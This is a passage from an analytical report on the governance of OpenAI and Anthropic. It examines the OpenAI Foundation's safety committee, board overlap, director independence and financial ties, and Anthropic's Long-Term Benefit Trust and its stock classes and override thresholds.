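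There is little sign that the committee has done so. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September and found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only that March, for grantmaking and general operations, and had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the Group is the part that "ensures safety". But the nonprofit's committee can overrule the Group on safety. The SSC may be using Group employees or consultants that OpenAI hasn't mentioned.

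Borrowed employees would ease the committee's workload but leave it dependent on the company. An engineer who prepares the committee's briefing on a new model has a manager at the Group, may own Group stock, and will want to be promoted there. Her position is much like that of the Gujarat auditors, whose customers were the plants they inspected. Whitmer told 80,000 Hours that leaving the job to four volunteer directors without staff of their own would be "a big failure mode".

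### Two boards with nine members in common

When the restructuring closed, all of the Foundation's eight directors except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. OpenAI said this overlap was meant to keep the mission and commercial success advancing together and "to avoid fragmented governance".

The restructuring agreements required one more Foundation-only director within a year. OpenAI had expected one of the existing directors to leave the Group's board, and California's text refers to a "current" director. That would have left six of eight directors, or 75 percent, on both boards. Instead, OpenAI added three directors in 2026. Two sit on both boards, and the third, Paul Christiano, sits only on the Foundation's. The overlap is now nine of eleven directors, or 82 percent, down from 88 percent at closing. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the agreement's first year, accepts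 that Christiano's appointment met the requirement but calls it the "bare minimum".

The SSC also overlaps with the Group's board. In November 2025, 80,000 Hours listed its members as Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. If all four have stayed, Christiano is the fifth member, and three of the five also vote on the Group's board. Most of the people who decide whether to halt a release would then also have to worry about the company's revenue as Group directors.

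The overlap most weakens the Foundation's power to appoint the Group's directors. If the Group's board neglects the mission, the Foundation can replace it, but nine of the eleven people voting would be voting on their own seats. Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the power would mostly protect them from large shareholders. It cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering such powers for the nonprofit, possibly to defend against a takeover bid by Musk.

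OpenAI's case for a shared board has some merit. Ben & Jerry's had a separate board, which ended up fighting its parent company in public. Directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards will at least know what the business is doing. But three or four shared directors could keep both boards equally informed, so the reason for having nine is unclear.

The main safeguard against divided loyalty is an annual training session that directors who serve on both boards must attend. Outside lawyers and the Group's own chief compliance officer teach them that their duties are to the mission and not to private interests.

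### Who counts as independent

The restructuring agreements require a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, and three of its committees (audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance) to consist only of independent directors. An independent director can't be an employee or a manager and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The Group's board decides whether a director meets that standard.

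OpenAI's board judges its own members' independence, as boards normally do. But Nasdaq also sets fixed limits, such as a cap on payments from the company. The clause in the California Attorney General's memorandum contains no amounts, no minimum time since a past job and no list of disqualifying relationships. It clearly excludes only people who work for the company, and Sam Altman is the only current board member who does.

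Not For Private Gain counted six Foundation directors, Altman among them, with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. All six also sit on the Group's board. Suppose that board applied the clause strictly and decided that every one of those ties could compromise a director's judgment:

9 directors − 6 with ties = 3 independent directors

A majority of nine is five, so the Group would breach its agreements with two states. To comply, its board has to find that at least two of the five outside directors with ties are independent despite those ties. That finding might be right, because some of the ties may be too small to matter. But the directors who make the judgment include those whose independence is in question, and a strict judgment would put their own company in breach.

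The clause also applies only to the Group's board, so it doesn't cover Kolter and Christiano, who aren't Group directors. Nothing in the memorandum requires the SSC's members to pass an independence test.

Passing the test also doesn't settle when a director must step out of a decision. The agreements call for "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but OpenAI hasn't published the details. It is therefore unclear whether a director with a large holding in a chip supplier could take part when the board discusses and votes on delaying a model. When the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment, it said he would stay out of matters involving OpenAI in his other job as a government adviser on AI, but that recusal protects his government employer.

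A stock market listing could tighten the rules slightly, because the exchange's fixed limits would apply to any director the Group called independent. OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race*. Since one shareholder appoints its whole board, OpenAI could probably claim the same "controlled company" exemption as Anthropic and avoid the exchange's requirement for an independent majority, though its promise to the attorneys general would still hold.

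### What OpenAI has not published

The commitments are public, but several of the documents that give them their meaning were still unpublished in September 2026, when Not For Private Gain went through them one by one:

- The written consent of September 15, 2024, in which the nonprofit's board set out the SSC's authority.
- The contract that gives the SSC its approval right over the Group. California's attorney general is due a copy.
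- The Support and Services Agreement, and any account of what the Group has supplied under it.
- The conflict-of-interest policy, and the names of the directors on the three independent committees.

OpenAI has also said little about the Foundation's warrant, and its public description omits how many shares the warrant could bring. The first two documents describe what a charity's committee may do on the public's behalf. Companies often have good reasons to keep contracts private, but it is hard to think of a trade secret these two would reveal.

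### The Foundation's own stake

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company, plus a right to all profits above certain caps. It gave up that right and received 26 percent of the Group and a warrant. If the company does only fairly well, the Foundation now has far more to gain or lose from changes in the company's value. But it benefits less from profits beyond the old caps, because it now gets about a quarter of them, plus whatever the warrant brings, instead of all of them.

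OpenAI valued the stake at $130 billion at closing, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole Group. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* cautions that such figures are estimates, because the shares don't trade publicly. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors who valued it at $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that money bought new shares, the older shares were worth the difference, and the Foundation owned 26 percent of those:

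0.26 × ($852 billion − $122 billion) = $190 billion

*Not For Private Gain* estimated that the Foundation's share of the company would have fallen to 22.3 percent, while its value rose by almost half.

The warrant starts to pay at a tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years. The annual growth this requires is the fifteenth root of ten, minus one:

10^(1/15) − 1 = 16.6 percent a year

If the price stays flat for one year, the Group has 14 years left to reach the same target:

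10^(1/14) − 1 = 17.9 percent a year

A year without price growth is a severe delay. If a safety halt held the price flat for three months, the required growth would rise only to 16.9 percent. On the March 2026 figures, the price had also already risen by about 46 percent, so the remaining growth required is roughly 14 percent a year.

Not For Private Gain describes the warrant's trigger as a tenfold rise within 15 years, and raises the concern that it gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed and might bias the SSC's decisions about releases. OpenAI's description weakens this argument because it bases the trigger on the price when the warrant expires, around 2040. Reaching the target in 2032 would earn nothing extra, and a disaster in 2039 could wipe out the gain, so speed would benefit the nonprofit financially only if it made the company more valuable in the long run.

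The warrant rewards risk more clearly than speed. In a hypothetical case, a cautious strategy is certain to multiply the share price by eight, while a reckless one has an equal chance of multiplying it by 14 or leaving it unchanged. The reckless strategy multiplies the price by 7.5 on average, so the Foundation's ordinary shares would be worth slightly more on average under the cautious one. But the warrant pays nothing if the price rises eightfold and pays well if it rises 14-fold. Whether the Foundation would expect to gain more overall from the reckless strategy depends on how many shares the warrant covers.

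OpenAI and its critics agree that the Foundation gains when the company does, but disagree about whether this is good. In October 2025, *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) presented it as the purpose of the design, because the Foundation can spend more on its mission as the company succeeds, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Critics worry that the Foundation, which is supposed to slow the company down when necessary, has about $190 billion that depends on the company's share price.

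The pressure may be weaker than that figure suggests. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of its stake. The law doesn't require it to pay out any minimum share of its assets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). If it lost nine tenths of its stake, it could still spend $1 billion a year for 19 years. A fall in the share price wouldn't force it to cancel a vaccine program any time soon, though its directors might still mind losing larger projects they hoped to fund later.

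The mission-only rule doesn't fully settle how much weight the Foundation's stake can have in a safety decision. The Foundation is a stockholder, so the rule bars directors from considering its financial interest for its own sake. But a director could argue that a higher share price serves the mission of benefiting humanity because it means more money for medical research. Taylor's defense of the stake uses the same reasoning. If the SSC accepted that argument when deciding on a release, the rule would exclude every shareholder's profit except the Foundation's. The public documents don't say whether the SSC may accept it.

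### The attorneys general and their critics

Jennings said that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security". California Attorney General Bonta similarly said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that safety came first and that charitable assets served their intended purpose. Neither relied only on OpenAI's account of the finances. The Delaware Department of Justice hired its own lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis, to examine the deal. Taylor claimed that OpenAI has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry, which is plausible because Anthropic is the only other large lab with anything comparable.

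Not For Private Gain agrees that the result substantially improves on the December 2024 plan, but still considers the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The two sides partly use different baselines. Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the entire business and the mission outranked profit in every decision. Now the mission outranks profit only in decisions about safety and security. People who think OpenAI would otherwise have carried out its 2024 plan will see the agreements as an improvement, while those who think the attorneys general could have refused any restructuring will see a loss.

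By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had rated three commitments as potentially breached: the mission-only rule, the promise of staff and resources for the Foundation, and the independent majority. Its evidence on the mission-only rule is the Hugging Face break-in and other safety incidents, which are alarming but don't show what any director considered. Its case on staffing is stronger, because OpenAI could answer it by naming the staff.

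The attorneys general can find out things that the public can't. Senior Group staff must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available twice a year. Either state could also sue. But California's right to hire experts at the Foundation's expense covers only transactions that require the 21 days' notice, such as a change of control, and not the SSC's decisions about models. Not For Private Gain says the attorneys general should insist on a written record, made at the time, of the SSC's reasons for each important decision. The memorandum doesn't require one, so if a model that the SSC approved later caused serious harm, investigators might have to rely on what SSC members remembered.

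## What Anthropic's governing documents give its Long-Term Benefit Trust

OpenAI negotiated its commitments with two attorneys general, and most of their text is public. Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) by itself in 2023 and disclosed few of the terms until it prepared to sell shares to the public, which it did in November 2026. The trust's main power is to elect four of the company's seven directors. Its trustees own no Anthropic stock, so they don't directly lose money if the share price falls. But people with enough votes can overrule the trust, and those best placed to do so own a lot of stock.

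### Why the trustees own no stock

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation let its directors give up some profit, but stockholders could still replace any who did so too often. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 post introducing the Trust, says directors needed "the requisite accountability and incentives" to balance profit against the company's mission in decisions with consequences far beyond Anthropic. The company therefore changed who elects most of them. If the new electors, the trustees, had owned stock, they would have had the same interest in growth as the old ones, so Anthropic set out to "insulate the Trustees from financial interest" in the company. A ban on equity doesn't cover other ties, such as business between Anthropic and a trustee's main employer.

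The trust's purpose is also less focused on safety than its reputation suggests. Anthropic's registration statement says the trust exists to help ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation", which include a return for stockholders. Anthropic's directors have to weigh that return when they decide a safety question, whereas OpenAI's directors have to ignore it. So an Anthropic director who votes to release a risky model because a delay would cost stockholders billions may be doing her job as the documents describe it.

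A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so someone else must be able to hold the trustees to their purpose. A Yale law professor and Anthropic's own lawyers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023 that the company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Those stockholders have much more reason to sue trustees who hurt the share price than trustees who let the company take too many risks.

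### How trustees get and keep their seats

Anthropic chose the first five trustees, of whom only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that existing trustees now elect new ones by majority vote after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. With four trustees in office, three have to agree.

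The committee has a right to notice but no veto. Because Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on it, management still hears about a candidate before the vote and can object informally. As with directors, the public record doesn't show who suggested a candidate.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. Short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who does no work, but also one who is difficult, presumably by a vote of the other trustees. A trustee who wanted to challenge the company would have at most a year before her term came up for renewal. Members of the Federal Reserve's board, by contrast, get 14-year terms, partly so that politicians can't threaten them with early replacement.

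Anthropic says the trustees bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Shah runs a global health charity, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Bernanke is an economist and Christopher Stubbs is an astrophysicist who advises the government on national security. None of them made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The lack of AI safety specialists matters less for picking directors, which mostly requires good judgment about people, than it would if the trustees had to decide whether those directors had made a serious mistake about a model.

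### A majority with nothing to spare

The trust started with the right to elect one director out of five, and Anthropic said in 2023 that this would grow to a majority within four years. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracked the labs' safety practices, obtained the company's charter from Delaware and analyzed it in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024). The charter gave the trust a second seat in July 2024 and a third, enough for a majority, that November. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four directors out of seven, according to Zinner.

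The trust's four directors are the smallest possible majority on a board of seven. If the other three directors all want to release a model, the trust's directors can stop them only if all four vote together. They lose their majority if one of them dissents or abstains because of a recusal, or if one of their seats is empty.

Zinner also reports that filling one of the four seats requires additional approval, so the trust can't do it alone. The effect depends on who gives the approval and on what grounds they can refuse. If they rejected every candidate, the trust would have three directors on a board of six.

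The board has already been in that position. Jay Kreps, one of the trust's directors, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October, when loops described the charter then in force. Under that charter, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted to release it, Dario Amodei would have decided. His shares in Anthropic would probably not have counted as a conflict under Delaware law. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

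A voting agreement may also limit the trust's choices. The same charter refers to this agreement, which the trust seems to have signed, and loops pointed out that it might commit the trust to electing directors in certain ways. The agreement was not public in October.

### What the trustees can do about a release

Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic's trustees cannot directly halt a release. The registration statement denies them any authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), so they have to work through advice and their choice of directors.

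Suppose the trustees think a new model is dangerous and Anthropic's managers plan to release it in two weeks. The trustees can urge their four directors to vote for a delay. If one disagrees, the trustees can remove him, find a replacement, and hope she reads the evidence and votes before the release date. The threat of removal might persuade him sooner. But trustees who picked him for his judgment would need to be very confident to override it on a technical question.

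The trustees also have to find out about the problem in time. Anthropic's charter entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions. loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and of a majority of the company's shares. Selling customers access to a new model probably isn't a transfer of the model, so for ordinary releases the trustees may depend on what their directors and the company choose to tell them.

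Bilanz describes the trust as able to block important company decisions, which seems to overstate its notice rights. Notice gives the trustees time to get their directors to block a decision by voting against it.

### Five classes of stock

For the listing, Anthropic separated the right to a share of its profits from the right to vote. Its registration statement describes five classes of common stock:

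| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, the founders and other ordinary stockholders | yes | one per share, 49.9 percent of the general vote in total |
| N | mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | yes | none, except where the law requires them |
| F | a company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | no | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
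| T | the trust (one share) | no | elects and removes the trust's four directors |
| E | employees other than the co-founders | no | only on certain limited matters |

The general vote elects the other three directors and settles most questions that go to stockholders. Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that the founders' single Class F share lets them win this vote however the public votes. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute the share's voting power. The founders and the trust therefore choose the whole board between them.

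The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Anthropic had asked its existing shareholders to approve this loss of influence. Investors are used to such requests. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

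The seven founders have to agree among themselves before they can use the Class F share. It takes a majority of those who remain in the founders' company, so at first four people decide. If no majority agrees, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if the founders deadlock over a board candidate whom 60 percent of Class A votes support, she gets:

0.60 × 49.9 + 0.60 × 50.1 = 60 percent

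In a deadlock the other stockholders effectively decide the result.

The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Three founders are therefore enough to keep the share in existence, and any two of them would control 50.1 percent of the general vote.

The founders' control doesn't depend on how much stock they own. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98 percent and keep a say over the share. That founder would have far less money at stake in a safety decision but just as much control over it. A drawback of the design is that the founders can't lose control by making bad decisions.

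Once the Class F share is gone, Class A stockholders will elect three directors on their own. The board will then split into three groups with three-year terms, which KSL compares to US Senate elections. About a third of the seats will come up for election each year, so a hostile buyer would need years to replace the directors elected by Class A stockholders, and the trust would still elect the majority. Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its Class T stock to someone who doesn't share the mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

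### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic expected the trust's structure to change. In the 2023 post, it called the structure an experiment and said that most changes would need the trustees' agreement. Anthropic also included "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained seats on the board.

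Two documents protect the trust. The charter creates the Class T stock, and the trust agreement sets out what the trustees may do with it and how the agreement itself can change. The charter has been the stronger protection. In October 2026, loops found nothing in it that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes.

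Stockholders could in principle amend the charter. The version that *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* examined in 2024 required a stockholder supermajority for changes to the trust's provisions, and also the votes of at least 75 percent of the board. On a board of seven, the same rule would mean:

7 × 0.75 = 5.25, so six directors

Only three directors come from outside the trust, so the board could weaken the trust only if at least three of the trust's four directors voted to do so. That would be very strong protection, but the trust agreement might contain an easier route that doesn't involve the board. loops reasoned that any mechanism for dissolving the trust had to be in that agreement, which Anthropic had not published at the time.

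Before the listing, the Financial Times reported that overriding the trust required 85 percent of voting power. Anthropic then adopted a new charter with new classes of stock, which may have changed the threshold and how votes are counted toward it. The 85 percent figure is still useful for working out which groups could reach a threshold that high.

The founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, or 1.68 billion together. Their share of the votes depends on the total number of Class A shares. The 846.8 million shares Anthropic put into its Public Benefit Fund were about 5 percent of the company, which implies some 17 billion shares before the offering and about 18 billion after it. Roughly a third of those are non-voting Class N, which leaves about 12 billion Class A shares, of which the founders own 14 percent.

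The table shows what share of the vote each group would have, counted with and without the founders' Class F share.

| Group voting to override | Including Class F | Class A only |
|---|---|---|
| All Class A holders except the founders | 43 percent | 86 percent |
| The founders alone | 57 percent | 14 percent |
| The founders and two thirds of other Class A shares | 86 percent | 71 percent |

Outside investors could not reach 85 percent alone if Class F counted. Without Class F, they would barely reach it, and only if practically every holder outside the founding group, including employees, voted the same way. That won't happen at a public company, because many stockholders never vote. Amazon and Google can't add many votes, because their Class N stock has none. It generally becomes Class A only when they sell it to an unaffiliated buyer, who then gets the votes.

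The founders couldn't reach 85 percent alone either. With Class F included, they would need about two thirds of the other Class A shares, so they would have to persuade employees, outside investors or both.

Outside investors would be in a stronger position if the Class F share disappeared. The founders would then have only their ordinary shares to protect them, and if they had given away 80 percent of those, their 14 percent would have shrunk to about 3 percent. Whoever received the shares might vote differently or sell them. An 85 percent vote would still be extremely hard to win, but no small group could be sure of blocking it. Outside investors could therefore have their best chance of overruling the trust in the years after the founders leave, when the trust should have the most influence over Anthropic.

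Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees, acting together, can currently overrule the trust. If the rule were simply 85 percent of the general vote, they could do so only if employees owned more than half of all Class A shares, or if the employees' special Class E stock counted toward the total.

Anthropic created the Class E stock to carry limited voting rights. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as giving employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues, and Popular AI describes the result as a vote on specified protections. The stock carries no share of the profits, but many employees who hold it also own ordinary Anthropic shares, so they have a financial interest in how they vote.

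### Whether the trust is powerless

Stein-Perlman made the best-known case against the trust in May 2024, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He argued that Anthropic used the trust as evidence that it would put safety ahead of profit, while withholding the facts outsiders needed to check this. He didn't claim to know that the trust was powerless, but Anthropic hadn't shown that it could do anything stockholders disliked. Stockholders could apparently overrule the trust, and the company hadn't said how large a majority they needed. If a few big investors held most of the shares, a supermajority might be easy to assemble. He also worried that the company and some stockholders might use a clause letting them enforce the trust agreement to control the trustees.

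One commenter on the post thought that Google and Amazon must have more power than the trust or the employees, because otherwise they wouldn't have invested in a company that might pause its work for months or years. Another replied that investors often accept some chance of losing everything if the expected return is high enough.

The sceptics have turned out to be mostly wrong on this point. Google and Amazon, which together own 28 percent of the company, accepted stock without votes. They may have influence through their contracts, but they can't vote to abolish the trust. Stein-Perlman read the charter later that year and found that the trust's provisions were hard to amend, which answered part of his concern. The questions about the trust agreement remained open because the charter couldn't settle them.

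He was right that the trust is only as independent as its override rule allows. In 2024, he and his readers worried mainly about large investors. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, the founders and their staff are now the people to worry about. They are also the people most likely to oppose the trust if it ever tries to stop something Anthropic's management wants to do.

Anthropic defends the founders' having this power by saying in its filing that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and that its provisions for future changes "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", KSL reports. The argument for flexibility is reasonable, because trustees can make mistakes, they choose their own successors, and nobody has run a structure like this long enough to know what goes wrong. Fried and Reiter favor an override for similar reasons.

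The argument about stewardship is weaker, because it makes the trust's independence depend on the people it is supposed to check. The trust matters most if the founders stop putting safety first, perhaps because a rival is about to overtake them, and that is when they would have a reason to overrule it. The founders and employees also have some of the largest personal stakes in Anthropic's share price, so keeping the trustees from owning stock does little good if stockholders can easily overrule them.

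How easily they could do so in practice is less clear. The founders need other votes, and many Anthropic employees joined because they care about safety, so these employees might refuse to help. As a listed company, Anthropic would now probably have to disclose a move against the trust, which would embarrass a company that sells itself partly on its governance. These obstacles are real but depend on what employees and customers think at the time. OpenAI's staff also cared about its mission, but in 2023 most of them sided with the chief executive.

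Mowshowitz expects the founders to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely" and the trust to take over once enough of them have left. This slightly underrates the trust. If its four directors agree, they can reject a release or dismiss the chief executive at a single meeting, even if a general vote would have gone the other way. The founders would need longer to override the trust because they would first have to organize the votes.

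## Financial ties of individual directors and trustees

Anthropic's trustees own none of its stock, which removes the most obvious financial tie. Most of the ties on record at AI labs involve something other than stock in the lab, such as a supplier, a customer or a future job. OpenAI's ties are better known than Anthropic's, mainly because Elon Musk's lawsuit brought private financial records into court. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) describes a list, shown in court in May 2026, of Sam Altman's stakes in companies that had done business with OpenAI.

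In October 2025 Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, repeated a watchdog project's finding that three other directors run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its growth. Not For Private Gain raised the same concern about the two bankers who joined the board in July 2026, and *OpenAI Report Card* listed directors' shares in a chip supplier.

| Director | On the SSC? | Outside interest | Source |
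|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | no | more than $2 billion in about nine companies that dealt with OpenAI | Reuters |
| Adam D'Angelo | yes | shares in Cerebras; runs Quora | *OpenAI Report Card*, Obsolete |
| Bret Taylor | no | runs Sierra | *OpenAI Report Card* |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | no | runs Global Infrastructure Partners | Obsolete |
| David Vélez | no | runs Nubank | Not For Private Gain |
| Robin Vince | no | runs BNY | Not For Private Gain |

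The other five Foundation directors are on none of these lists. Four of them sit on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), assuming Paul Christiano's arrival is the only change to its membership since November 2025. So one of the five committee members, who can halt a release, has a reported tie, compared with five of the six directors who aren't on the committee. That is reassuring about the committee, although someone missing from a critic's list may still have ties.

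### The committee that decides on releases

D'Angelo has the clearest financial tie of anyone on the SSC. He owns shares in the AI chip designer Cerebras, as do Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. About two months after the restructuring agreements, OpenAI signed a contract with Cerebras that *OpenAI Report Card* values at $20 billion. The newsletter Analytics Drift gives $10 billion, which may be the value of an earlier version of the contract. Either amount is very large for Cerebras, whose revenue in the first half of 2024 was $136 million.

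This puts D'Angelo in much the same position as the hypothetical director who owned stock in her lab's chip supplier, because a cut in OpenAI's orders would hurt Cerebras badly. How much D'Angelo would lose depends on the size of his holding, which the report card does not give. If the stock fell by 5 percent, a $10 million stake would lose $500,000, but a $100,000 stake would lose only $5,000. A short delay to a new model might not affect Cerebras at all if OpenAI has to pay for the capacity either way.

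D'Angelo's other tie is harder to interpret. He co-founded Quora, a question-and-answer company that runs Poe, a service offering chatbots from many labs. A halted release would deprive Poe of a new OpenAI model, but Poe could offer a rival's model instead. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, when Poe already relied on OpenAI's models, so the tie evidently didn't deter him.

Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a co-founder of Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security weaknesses. AI labs are natural customers for such a company, and a contract with OpenAI would give Kolter a financial tie to the lab he oversees. He would then have a reason to keep OpenAI happy as a customer. But the contract might also make him more cautious, because stricter safety requirements mean more testing.

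Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021, and OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that carried a share of its profits. Former employees could keep these units, which have since become extremely valuable, so he may still own some. He was also one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which he left in 2024. He has served as an overseer at two competing labs, which shows how small the pool of candidates is.

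The remaining two members come from outside the AI industry. Paul Nakasone is a retired general who ran the National Security Agency, and Nicole Seligman is a lawyer and former Sony executive. Like American charities generally, the Foundation has to list each director's pay on its annual tax return. But the return doesn't show what directors own, so the public may not learn about their holdings, which are the larger kind of financial tie.

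### Altman's investments

Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI. In 2023 OpenAI said that his only interest in the company was a small indirect one, through an investment fund of the startup incubator Y Combinator. Apart from that fund, he would pass the test that Anthropic applies to its trustees. But that test can miss other financial ties, such as his outside investments.

Sam Altman's largest reported stake, worth about $1.65 billion, is in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company. Analytics Drift also lists $633 million in Stripe, which processes payments, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on slowing aging. The three stakes total about $2.5 billion. Altman also testified that he had invested in Reddit and Cerebras, according to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*.

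These companies gain from OpenAI in different ways. Stripe earns fees when people buy things through ChatGPT, Reddit sells OpenAI access to its users' posts, and Retro has used an OpenAI model in its research. Stripe and Reddit have many other customers, so a delayed model would hardly affect them. Helion and Cerebras depend much more on how fast AI companies expand.

Altman has no seat on the SSC, so he can't vote on whether it halts a release. He still has considerable influence over releases, because he runs the company that proposes them and votes on both boards. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that Altman defended himself in court partly by pointing to the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI, which he put at over $200 billion, and argued that no other course would have brought a charity so much. The stake is fair evidence that the charity has prospered,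 but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's contracts with his companies were good.

Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI is worth $30 billion, although he invested none of his own money (WTOP, 2026). A 10 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost him $3 billion, probably far more than his Cerebras shares are worth. He sits on neither board, so he is a manager rather than an overseer, but the overseers rely on managers like him for much of their information.

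### Helion

Helion aims to build nuclear fusion power plants and doesn't yet sell electricity. Altman invested $375 million in the company in 2021, and GeekWire reports that he later confirmed in court that he owns about a third of it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) notes that he chaired its board until recently. He left the board in March 2026.

In 2024 OpenAI agreed that it could buy power from Helion if Helion's technology worked. Sam Altman was then chief executive of OpenAI and chair of Helion. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's stake in Helion Energy draws scrutiny*, he knew of a second agreement in March 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* describes the companies as being in talks about a purchase, so the second agreement may not have been final.

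OpenAI's purchases are only part of the concern. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Altman pressured OpenAI to invest in companies he partly owns, including Helion. An investment could help him more directly than a power contract, because the price OpenAI paid would help to set the value of his own shares. If it raised Helion's value by a tenth, his stake would gain:

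$1.65 billion × 0.10 = $165 million

Altman told the court that he consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, also testified that Altman had stepped out of the Helion discussions, and called him "transparent". This testimony is hard to reconcile with the Journal's report. Both could be true if Altman argued for an investment early on and then left the formal decision to others, but in that case his recusal came too late to keep his interest out of the matter, because his staff would already have known what he wanted.

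The evidence for a financial conflict of interest is strong. Altman confirmed his tie to Helion under oath, and OpenAI did business with the company while he chaired it. There is much less evidence that the tie affected a decision about safety. Delaying a model by three months would do little to Helion, which has no electricity to sell yet, but a decision to build AI more slowly for ten years could hurt it badly, because much of its value rests on the expectation that data centers will need enormous amounts of power.

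The same distinction applies to most of Altman's investments. People who cite the $2 billion as a reason to distrust OpenAI's safety decisions usually have evidence about whether OpenAI paid a fair price for something. That evidence is relevant to his character and to whether the board can supervise him, but it doesn't show that his stake in a fusion company led him to release a model too early.

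### Recusal with nine companies

Recusal works for a contract with one company. If OpenAI is deciding whether to buy power from Helion, Altman can leave the room while directors with no Helion shares compare Helion's offer with others. OpenAI also has an audit committee that reviews possible conflicts. It set up the committee after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023. The Decoder reports that a congressional committee has asked for the documents on the audit committee's work.

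It gets harder when one person has interests in nine companies. Suppose Altman wants to stay out of every decision that could make him richer, and OpenAI faces these four:

1. Whether to sign a power contract with Helion. He steps out, and the board loses little.
2. Whether to buy chips from Nvidia. Helion isn't involved and neither is Cerebras, but turning Nvidia down could mean a larger order for Cerebras, so he should probably step out again.
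3. How much power and computing OpenAI will need in 2030. A high forecast helps both Helion and Cerebras, although no contract is on the table.
4. Whether to hold back a model for six months. The decision could affect several of his companies at once, in different directions and by amounts that nobody can estimate well.

Altman can't recuse himself from the third and fourth decisions and still do his job. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's stake in Helion Energy draws scrutiny*, he acknowledged in court that he spends a large share of his time securing energy and computing capacity. A strict recusal rule would exclude him from much of what he does, while a lenient one would cover only contracts that name one of his companies. The lenient rule is much easier to follow, but it would let a person truthfully say that he had always recused himself even if he had helped make the decisions that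 mattered most to his fortune.

The people who decide in his absence also matter. Any staff who negotiate with Helion report to him and know what he owns. The directors are more independent, but several have outside interests of their own. Taylor's point about openness applies here, because the directors can't allow for an interest they don't know about. But the coin experiment suggests that openness is weak protection when nobody can say exactly what the right answer is.

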